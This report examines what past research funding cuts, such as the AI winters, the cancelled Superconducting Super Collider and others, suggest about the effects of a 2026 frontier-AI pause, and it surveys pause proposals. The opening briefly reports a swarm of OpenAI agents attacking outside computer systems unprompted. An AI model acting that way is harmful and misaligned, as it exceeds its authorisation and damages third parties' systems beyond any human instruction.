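# What past research funding cuts reveal about the effects of an AI pause

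## What an AI pause would stop and what funding cuts can show

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt or limit on some part of frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable general-purpose AI models. A company can pause by choice, or a government can order it to. In 2026 a handful of mostly private companies do this work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main inputs are skilled people and compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models. Calls to slow them down grew much louder during the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being told to.

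The debate over a pause is mostly about its effects. Supporters expect it to slow AI down long enough for safety research to catch up. Some opponents expect it to scatter researchers across other companies and countries. Others think it would only delay a jump in capability, since chips and ideas would accumulate while training was stopped. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position.

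There is little direct evidence for any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed some training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but no government has stopped the field as a whole. The closest thing to a test is what happened when governments and companies abruptly withdrew money from a research field or forbade its use for one line of work. Seven such cases left a usable record: the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s, when AI lost its funders; the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the US Congress canceled; the rise and fall of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research; interrupted grants and shrinking federal programs; Soviet science after 1991; the American limits on embryonic stem cell funding; and the pauses on risky virus research.

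### The kinds of pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The proposals of 2026 differ widely in what they would stop.

The bluntest kind of pause is a halt to training and to the research behind it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, set out a version in August 2026 in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It suggested that the government could order companies to spend all their compute on inference, which means running existing models for customers, as a stopgap until rules that let training resume were ready. By December the group had made a halt the center of its advice. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for the United States to pause AI research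 and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders prove determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the US resume development as slowly as it can without losing.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September, though Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. President Trump opposes any slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that he answered Amodei, Sam Altman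 of OpenAI and Elon Musk by saying that whoever wins with AI wins.

Amodei argues for "pacing", which means slowing the rate at which models improve, and the September essay states that this does not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Six days later, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he rejected a pause by the United States alone but thought governments should try for a global one, though he put the chance of China joining at "very low".

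A halt frees compute, and it matters where that compute goes. The economist Li Gan models two uses of it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In one, customers get all of it, and in the other, safety research gets the share that capability research used to have. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months whether or not it is training anything. A laboratory that starts a year late therefore has four times as much, and needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to repeat its original progress at the same speed. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late, with the rest of its compute free for other work.

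A cap on compute is milder, and the term can mean two things. One is a limit on the share of a company's compute that may go to making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In its example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has floated a shift in the same direction, according to Leicht, who thinks such limits look fairly easy to game.

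The other meaning of a pause is a ceiling on the size of any single training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Only four specify a threshold above which training would be illegal, and the thresholds run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a ceiling on training compute would not pause progress even if it were set below current practice, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

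Under a waiting period, a laboratory may not use a newly trained model for further AI research until a set number of days has passed. Training and most research continue, and the rule slows only the loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait; the August proposal suggested about nine months.

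A hold on release applies once a model is finished. Amodei would let the government block commercial releases, internal use and training when they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power despite expecting bitter disputes over individual decisions. The Sanders–Casar bill would require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, rejects any approval regime. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he argues instead that companies are free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline them.

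The most far-reaching proposal is an international ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is low; by the researchers' estimate, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. Any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips would have to be in a monitored facility, and the halt could last for decades.

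The draft would also ban some research, because better algorithms get more capable models out of the same compute. Algorithmic progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit two years from now would match one using about nine times as much compute today. The draft therefore covers researchers as well as hardware. It estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of these researchers, and verification would include interviews with them.

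Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this type, including one for a "Global Compute Pause Button", also depend on ways of metering and controlling chips that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. Lifland still counts the draft among the deals worth negotiating for. Amodei thinks a looser outcome is more realistic, in which democracies hold China back with export controls and China limits its own AI for fear of what it could do to the Communist Party. How much the United States would lose by pausing alone is disputed. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a ninefold lead in compute gives the country room to slow down.

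### Four questions for each case

A canceled particle accelerator and the collapse of the Soviet Union seem to have little in common, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every case. What happened to the field's output (its papers, patents and discoveries)? What happened to its people? What happened to the location and funding of the work? What happened after support returned?

Changes in research output after funding cuts bear on whether an AI pause would slow research, and by how much. A funding shock, a large and sudden fall in the money available, does not necessarily reduce output in proportion. A laboratory that loses a fifth of its budget may lose a twentieth of its papers if it drops its weakest projects first, or half of them if it loses the one technician who can run the main instrument.

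What happened to researchers after past funding cuts bears on the fear that an AI pause would scatter them. Researchers can wait out a bad year, change subject, go into industry, emigrate or leave science, and these are very different losses. Someone who changes subject can come back. But much of what a field knows is in the heads of those who do the work, and if they leave for good, later money has to be spent on training their replacements before it produces any results.

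While the restriction lasts, a state, a company, a foreign government or another source may replace the lost money (substitution). Or the restricted work may move to a place or employer the rule doesn't cover (relocation). Both weaken a restriction, and relocation can also move the work to somewhere people are less careful.

When support returns, output may rebound toward the level it would have reached without the cut. If the field still trails its former path after the rebound, the remaining gap is the lasting delay. The similar worry about an AI pause is a compute overhang, in which unused compute builds up during the pause and allows a sudden leap when it ends.

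### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Suppose a government cuts the budget of one field, and the field goes from 100 papers a year to 90. The obvious reading is that the cut cost ten papers a year. That reading assumes the field would have stood still with its money intact. But suppose a similar field that kept its budget went from 100 papers to 120 over the same years. The cut field would probably have grown too, and the better estimate of the effect is

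(90 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −30.

The 120 papers are an estimate of the counterfactual, what would have happened without the cut, which nobody can observe. The calculation is called difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. It can also show that a cut did less harm than it seemed to. If the second field had dropped to 80 papers, the same fall from 100 to 90 would count as a relative gain of ten. In a growing field, though, simply comparing output before and after a cut always makes the cut look less harmful than it was, and frontier AI is growing very fast. Models could be better at the end of a pause than at the start even if the pause had delayed progress by a year.

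The choice of the second field matters because the method assumes that both fields would have changed by the same amount without the cut. No data can prove this, but it is plausible if the two have moved together for a long time. If the fields differ much in size, the comparison should be in percentages, since 20 percent growth adds 200 papers to a field of 1,000 but only 20 to a field of 100. The reason for the cut matters as well. If a government cuts a field because it is producing fewer results, the field was about to decline anyway, and a careless analysis will attribute that decline to the cut. A cut that comes from an accident of the budget calendar is much more informative.

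The comparison field must also be unaffected by the cut. Suppose the cut field publishes 90 papers and the comparison field publishes 120, five of them by researchers who moved there because of the cut. Comparing the two totals gives a loss of 30 papers. But without the cut the comparison field would have published 115, so the cut field lost 25. Science as a whole lost 20, because the researchers who moved still published five papers.

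This last problem would be severe for AI. If one country paused, its rivals would be the natural comparison group, but they might speed up by hiring its researchers, or they might slow down too. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese companies to progress more slowly if American ones pause, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If every country paused, there would be no comparison group.

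An event study repeats the comparison for each year before and after the shock. In an invented example, the gap between the two fields is zero in each of the three years before the cut, then −15, −30, −20, −10 and −10 papers in the five years after it. The zero gap before the cut supports the choice of comparison field; a gap that was already widening would discredit it. After the cut, the affected field recovers only partly. If the comparison field grows by five papers a year, the remaining gap of ten papers is a lasting delay of two years. The affected field also published 85 fewer papers over the five years, and the partial recovery in yearly output does not replace them.

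A gap between one field that lost funding and one comparison field could arise by chance alone. Estimates are much more reliable when a cut hits hundreds of laboratories to different degrees, as some cuts in American medical research did. Evidence from an event like the end of the Soviet Union needs more caution, because it happened only once and changed much besides science budgets.

A funding cut removes wages and equipment, whereas most proposed AI pauses would forbid certain uses of equipment and leave wages in place. Even a perfect estimate of a cut's effects would therefore not be an estimate of a pause's effects. A company under a compute cap still owns its chips and pays its researchers, and it may earn more from customers than before. Researchers then have less reason to leave, and the work can restart sooner. The limits on stem cell and virus research are closer to this situation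 than the periods of low funding in AI or physics, because they restricted particular work and left most laboratories open.

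## The AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s

AI research has lost its funders twice, in periods known as AI winters. The first is usually dated from 1974 to 1980, and the second from the late 1980s through most of the 1990s. Both times, researchers had promised more than they could deliver, and funders lost patience. The evidence consists of historical accounts and a few counts. Most of the government money had gone to a handful of laboratories, so there is no large set of more and less affected groups to compare. Historians also disagree about whether the first winter happened at all.

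### Lighthill's report and British AI

In the early 1970s Britain's two main centers of AI research, the universities of Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, doubted that the field was producing results. In 1971 it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to survey the field, though he had no background in AI. He consulted about fifty people, billed the council for 39 days of work and submitted his survey in 1972.

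Lighthill's independence is doubtful. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council indicated what it wanted before he began. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh goes further, writing that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

Lighthill divided AI into three parts. The first was advanced automation, meaning machines for practical tasks in industry. The second was the use of computers to study the brain. The third was a "bridge" between them, the attempt to build robots and a general science of machine intelligence, which Michie's laboratory was pursuing. Lighthill approved of automation and brain research because each could be judged by something outside itself, a working machine or the facts of biology. He thought the bridge had achieved very little,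 and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as one field.

Lighthill also raised a technical objection, the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs of the time worked by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with every step. If each step offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill concluded that, for programs that prove mathematical theorems, the explosion would quickly cancel out any gain from faster machines. He admired SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed English commands about a table of toy blocks, but warned against generalizing from one success. His caution was justified, as SHRDLU's creator, Terry Winograd, later admitted that he had carefully scripted the demonstration and that the program never worked reliably even on its blocks.

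In 1973 the council published the survey as the *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, with comments from four scientists. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked alongside Michie at Edinburgh, largely agreed with it, but Michie wrote a long defense of the field and asked for more money. John McCarthy of Stanford objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that anyone who took the report's three-way division seriously would "lose intellectual contact" with most AI researchers.

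Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterward, but gives no amounts. The departures of scientists are easier to trace, and funding cuts don't fully explain them. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped to run the Edinburgh department, left for Bristol in 1970 with a grant from the Medical Research Council, before Lighthill's report was commissioned. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex in 1974. He had already fallen out with colleagues over administration and access to the computer, and his salary came from a Royal Society professorship that he kept until 1988. Both men continued to do research in Britain.

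Work continued at both main centers. Longuet-Higgins developed important methods for computer vision at Sussex. In a 1982 letter that Agar found, Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, claimed that his report had helped Edinburgh by letting the university reorganize the work and sideline Michie. In October of that year, two Cambridge scientists reviewing British AI called for a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that nine lean years had done some harm.

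### DARPA's turn to practical work

In the United States, most of the money for AI came from DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. From 1962 it built up large groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon and asked them for very little in return. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that the agency asked no questions in the 1960s and that researchers spent the money as they thought right.

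In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from supporting research without a direct military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but the department went on following it. In 1975 George Heilmeier became director of DARPA and demanded that researchers state what every project would deliver and when. AI researchers told him that his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions, which he thought was irresponsible.

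*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that draws on DARPA's own files, gives the best figures. Heilmeier held the computing office's total budget flat during his two years, a time of high inflation. The share of that budget going to basic research fell from about 60 percent early in the decade to 42 percent by fiscal 1980. On a flat budget, that shift would cut the money for basic research by nearly a third. The office also paid for networks and other computing, so the figures give only a rough idea of what AI lost.

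Accounts of the size of the cut conflict. *Is an "AI winter" coming?* (Kahn, 2025) says that by 1974 American funding for AI was a fraction of its 1960s level. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) found that funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, though demands for reports and tangible results grew. The council's account is more convincing. Kahn's history is loose in places (it wrongly says that Parliament commissioned the Lighthill report), and the council's account fits a shift toward applied work within a flat budget much better than it fits a collapse.

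The cuts fell hardest on particular lines of work, such as robotics. DARPA moved money out of that field, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where a team had built a mobile robot called Shakey. When the money ran out, Peter Hart, a researcher there, switched to programs that advised geologists. He then ran an AI laboratory for the oil services company Schlumberger and co-founded a company in 1983. Lighthill's influence on these changes is uncertain. One historian cited by the National Research Council credits his report with sharpening the focus of American AI, but Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said it had no effect in the United States.

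Speech recognition is the clearest example of what a cut did to a single program. In 1971 DARPA began to pay several groups a total of $3 million a year to build a machine that could understand continuous speech. The target was modest: a few speakers, no background noise and a 1,000-word vocabulary. The program was to run for two five-year phases. At the end of the first, a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but DARPA and the researchers had never agreed on how to test whether a system met the target. DARPA's managers decided that the program had failed and dropped the second phase.

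IBM and a few other companies continued speech research. Two of the Carnegie Mellon students, James and Janet Baker, finished their doctorates in 1975 and went to IBM, moved to an Exxon subsidiary in 1979, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, at many of the same institutions, and this time agreed on the tests in advance. Dragon won a DARPA contract in 1986. The public program stopped for about eight years, but some of its people kept working on the problem throughout, for private employers. The statistical method that the Bakers had developed at Carnegie Mellon became the basis of the leading commercial dictation program of the 1990s.

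### A growing field with less money at the top

Membership in AI's professional society grew during DARPA's cuts, which suggests that the cuts did not shrink the field as a whole. The society, SIGART, is the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists. Haigh reports that SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977. Haigh concludes that the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs, while AI spread to many other universities.

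AI gained members relative to the ACM, a rough comparison group. But joining a society takes little commitment, and a member may be a student who subscribes to a newsletter rather than a funded researcher. The membership figures, which Haigh presents as a first step, rule out a general collapse of interest but don't show how much research the cuts prevented.

One branch of AI, neural networks, did lose most of its US government funding after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book about perceptrons in 1969. Perceptrons were simple networks of artificial neurons that learned a task from examples instead of following written rules. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell had built them in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron could not compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one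 of two statements is true. Networks with more layers don't have this limit, but nobody then had a good way to train them.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in his Edinburgh thesis *Historical sociology of neural network research*, describes this as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In his account, the proofs alone did not settle it. The rival symbolic approach, which had computers manipulate symbols by logical rules, was becoming the established form of AI, with its own funding and authority, and this made the most damaging reading of the book the official one. Textbooks preserved that reading. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The most popular one never mentioned neural networks, and a leading textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences.

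The effects of a budget cut can therefore outlast the cut when the approach that lost funding is also no longer taught. A student trained in 1980 would hardly have known there was an abandoned approach to go back to.

### Expert systems and the fear of Japan

The first recovery came from the laboratories that had kept their funding. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum's group developed expert systems, programs that apply a few hundred if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Work on MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, ran from 1972 to 1980, almost exactly the years of the supposed winter. A Carnegie Mellon researcher then built XCON for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, to work out which parts each customer's order needed. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

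DARPA had started to restore funding before this success. In 1979 the new head of its computing office took the job on condition of a larger budget, which reached $82 million by 1982. Foreign competition then turned this modest restoration into a boom. In October 1981 Japan's industry ministry announced a ten-year program to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human intelligence. Roland and Shiman point out that the United States was ahead of Japan in nearly every part of computing. But Japan had just overtaken American carmakers and television manufacturers, and Feigenbaum campaigned hard on the threat. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a program with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years, and promised the armed forces a self-driving land vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey program,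 a joint effort of government, industry and universities, and the European Community responded with ESPRIT.

Alvey had an AI strand called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", so a decade after the Lighthill report the British government was again funding much the same subject. Rivalry with another country did more to restore the funding than any new research result. This gives some reason to doubt that an American AI pause would hold while China continued.

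Private money followed, and by 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year. Federal spending on AI research rose too, according to figures that the National Research Council reproduces, in millions of dollars:

| Year | DARPA, basic research | DARPA, applied research | All federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 78 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41 | 138 | 252 |
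| 1987 | 44 | 135.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 151 | 274 |

### The second winter

The boom ended in several markets at once, beginning with Lisp machines. These were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. The main makers, Symbolics, Lisp Machine Inc. and Texas Instruments, sold to a small number of AI groups, while Sun Microsystems and other makers of general workstations had a much broader market and could improve their machines much faster. In 1987 new workstations from Sun, along with better desktop computers, made the special hardware unnecessary, and by Kahn's account the market disappeared within a year. The cause was cheaper computers, which AI researchers could also buy, rather than a funder's decision.

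Expert systems failed more slowly. They broke down on cases their rules did not cover, they could not learn, and people had to keep the rules up to date. Haigh (2024), in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, the most famous in the world. Few companies could afford that, especially when a shortage of specialists had driven up salaries. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, traced the four best-known vendors, none of which exists today. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, Teknowledge closed sometime between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019.

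DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Jack Schwartz, a New York University computer scientist who doubted the value of AI, especially expert systems, took over the agency's computing office that November and cut both. Budget cuts across the Reagan administration had already squeezed the Strategic Computing program. Over the next few years, DARPA moved its computing money toward supercomputers for scientific calculation and let the program lapse without announcing its end.

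The federal figures stop in 1988, too early to show most of this decline. DARPA's basic AI research funding fell by 18 percent that year, while its applied work still grew. The only later figures are for a broader budget line that covered DARPA's basic AI research along with microelectronics and other subjects. It shrank from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Civilian agencies made up part of the difference at first, increasing their spending on basic AI research from $12 million in 1984 to $35 million in 1988.

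The Fifth Generation project is a different case because nobody cut it. It ran for its planned ten years, until 1992, but produced no machines that companies wanted to buy. Like the Lisp machine makers, its engineers had built specialized hardware in a decade when general-purpose hardware was improving very quickly.

Haigh does accept that this winter was real. In *Between the Booms* (2024) he reports that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its low around 1999. Senator counted the word "expert" in eight of 21 paper titles at the main American conference for AI applications in 1991, and in one of 17 in 1995. Between 1995 and 2010, no Turing Award, computing's highest prize, went to work in AI.

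Other measures of AI activity kept rising. The number of AI-related US patents grew from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though partly because the rules on patenting algorithms changed. In South Korea, funding and publications grew steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Many expert systems also survived under other names. Oracle built rule processing into its database software, and companies that would no longer buy an expert system bought similar software sold as "business logic". Counts of the terms "expert system" or "artificial intelligence" therefore exaggerate the decline.

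The effect on researchers was uneven. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers whose jobs depend on grants.

### Neural networks return

The method that eventually revived AI arrived just before the second winter. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks of several layers with backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection accordingly. Researchers soon had networks that read handwritten letters and steered a car along a highway. Then progress stalled, because training took too long and needed more data than was available for most tasks. Many in the field gave up on neural networks a second time.

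Two developments from outside AI removed those limits. The internet produced enormous amounts of digital text and images, and from 2004 researchers tried training networks on graphics processing units, chips designed for video games that do many similar calculations at once. In 2012, networks trained this way achieved a breakthrough in image recognition. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems also gave neural network researchers the computing power they needed.

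The cuts had little effect on computing power or data. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer-related research in the 1950s but only 15 percent by 1979, largely because the computer industry had grown so much. AI was a tiny part of that industry's work, and chips kept improving at the same rate after DARPA lost interest in AI. The cuts may even have helped with data. Heilmeier, who cut DARPA's AI funding, judged research by its usefulness. This test hurt AI but suited computer networking, which the same office was funding and which led to the internet. Some of the data that later revived neural networks can be traced to that networking program.

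Lighthill's argument about faster machines was right for programs that search through possibilities, where a thousandfold gain in speed allows three more steps. But neural networks use extra compute to learn from more examples, and they improved enormously as compute grew. Almost nobody was working on them in the early 1970s.

### Did the winters delay AI?

Researchers often say that the funding cuts delayed AI. Neural network researchers in particular blamed Minsky for delaying their field by decades. Nobody seems to have estimated the delay with a proper comparison group, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

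The AI winters are hard to use as evidence about a pause, mainly because funders cut AI in response to disappointing results. Progress was slow after 1974, but it had also been slow before then, which is why funders were receptive to Lighthill's report. The slowness had causes other than the cuts, such as weak computers and methods that worked only on toy problems. The second winter presents the same difficulty, since DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle after it had performed badly.

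None of the possible comparison groups shows what effect the funding cuts had. Relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables, went on the market at about the same time as expert systems, also through start-ups close to universities. Databases prospered and expert systems did not, but customers found databases more useful, so a difference in funding would not explain the gap. South Korea increased its AI funding while America cut its own, but South Korea started from a much smaller base. Comparing neural networks with the rest of AI leads to the absurd conclusion that cuts are good for a field, because neural networks lost their funding first and lost more of it, and fifty years later they have replaced nearly everything else.

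DARPA's eight-year gap in funding speech recognition probably delayed Dragon's dictation program by much less than eight years, because the company was waiting for faster desktop computers anyway. While the Bakers were at IBM, their program needed about an hour on a mainframe to decode one sentence. If the sentence lasted five seconds, the program was 720 times too slow for live use. By a rough calculation, computers that double in speed every two years take about 19 years to become 720 times faster, which leads from the late 1970s to the late 1990s. Dragon released its program for ordinary PCs in July 1997. The match is partly luck, because PCs started well behind mainframes, the methods improved, and the vocabulary had grown from 1,000 words to 23,000.

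Much the same reasoning applies to neural networks. A commenter on *The perceptron controversy*, an online essay, points out that a leading microprocessor of 1971 had only 2,300 transistors. Even if the Navy had kept funding Rosenblatt's line of work and someone had popularized backpropagation in 1975, nobody could have trained a useful large network on such hardware. A delay is more plausible later. Researchers first tried graphics chips in 2004, and the breakthrough in image recognition came eight years after that. By then the field had dismissed neural networks twice, and the breakthrough might have come sooner if more people had been working on them. That would be a delay of years, not the decades that Minsky's critics had in mind.

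Not all of this carries over to an AI pause. During the winters, the ideas were ahead of the hardware, so a shortage of researchers did limited harm because the hardware would have slowed them anyway. Frontier AI in 2026 has plenty of compute and is progressing quickly, so a pause would interrupt work that was succeeding. A pause as long as the first winter would probably set the field back much more than that winter did.

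Progress in hardware also depends on AI now. In the 1980s, chips improved because people wanted office computers and, later, video games. Kahn put spending on AI data centers at about $350 billion for 2025 alone, nearly all of it private. If a pause left companies free to buy chips and serve customers, compute would improve while research was held back, as happened during the AI winters. People who expect a compute overhang worry about this situation. If a pause also reduced sales of AI services, it would probably slow chip progress too, which the AI winters never did.

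Senator compares the expert systems boom with the present one and finds the same excitement on a much larger scale. The number of papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the main American AI conference rose from two in 2023 to 264 in 2025, and corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024. He thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, as the expert systems boom did, in a gradual return to realistic expectations, or in "explosion", his term for a technology that meets its promises and transforms the world. Expert systems and Lisp machines lost their funding because they did not work well enough, whereas a pause would stop AI because it works too well, and no government has yet tried that.

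## The cancelled Superconducting Super Collider

The US Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a giant particle accelerator, in October 1993, when about a fifth of the tunnel had been dug. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York congressman who led the opposition, said it was good science but "not affordable science", according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. Funders gave up on AI during the AI winters because its results disappointed them, but few people doubted the SSC's scientific value. In this respect the SSC is a better guide to a pause. The evidence is still only descriptive, consisting of budgets, staff counts and people's recollections from a single project.

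### A machine for finding the Higgs boson

An accelerator drives particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Some of the collision energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. The SSC would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas. The protons would have collided at 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), about twenty times the energy of the best American machine, the Tevatron at Fermilab near Chicago. The main target was the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in the 1960s as the sign of a field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Physicists did not know how heavy it would be, so they asked for enough energy to find it at any plausible mass.

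Politics also influenced the choice of energy. CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, had discovered two important particles in 1983, and the Reagan administration wanted the lead back. President Reagan approved the SSC in January 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion.

By October 1993 the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). The money had paid for 14.5 miles of finished tunnel, parts of the smaller accelerators that would feed the ring, a few buildings, and prototypes of the 10,000 magnets needed to steer the beams. About 2,100 people worked for the project. The project had produced no particle physics results, and could not produce any until the whole ring was working.

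Rising costs explain much of the decision to cancel the collider. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989, $8.3 billion in 1991 and about $11 billion in 1993. A redesign of the magnets added roughly $2 billion, and President Clinton's plan to build more slowly reduced the yearly cost but raised the total. The government had counted on $1.7 billion from abroad, but by 1992 only India had pledged anything, $50 million in goods. The historian Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, thinks the missing foreign money mattered less than the end of the Cold War and the concentration of the contracts in five states. Congress had long funded particle physics partly in case it led to another discovery as important to the military as the atomic bomb. On October 19, 1993, the House of Representatives rejected the collider by 282 votes to 143, four years after approving its construction by 331 to 92.

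### Where the staff went

Congress told the Department of Energy to use the $640 million intended for the project in fiscal 1994 to close it down. Between Thanksgiving and Christmas, the laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people. Full-time staff could receive up to 90 days' pay from the date of notice, under the terms that AIP reprinted in *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). John Peoples, the director of Fermilab, took charge of the closure and said he would hire 18 of the SSC's 150 particle physicists.

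The laboratory had 190 physicists with doctorates. The last of them left for a new job in mid-June 1995, twenty months after the vote, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995). *Science* reported on October 28, 1994, that about half had found work outside the field, but the basis for that figure is unclear. Physics Today called it an estimate, while Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) called it a survey, and neither explained whom *Science* had asked or how many had answered. The figure also dates from only a year after the cancellation, when some of the physicists had not yet left.

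Half of 190 is about 95 people, in an American field of a few thousand. This group was also unusually exposed to the cancellation. Riordan (2016), a historian of science, writes in *A Bridge Too Far* that many of the SSC's original designers returned to tenured posts after 1988 instead of moving to Texas, while many younger physicists without tenure did move. Other physicists worked on the collider from universities and national laboratories, which kept paying them after the cancellation. Therefore, probably well below half of everyone who had worked on the SSC left physics.

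Some of those who left went into finance. Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors, was at Fidelity Investments by February 1994, thanks to a consulting firm whose president had been a physicist. The Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom's Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* recounts that Cas Milner lost all the equity in his Dallas house and found that Wall Street wanted his mathematical skills. George Yost, a former leader of the detector project Dunlea had worked on, taught himself programming and looked for contract work while hoping for a job in physics. These stories don't show how many people made similar moves.

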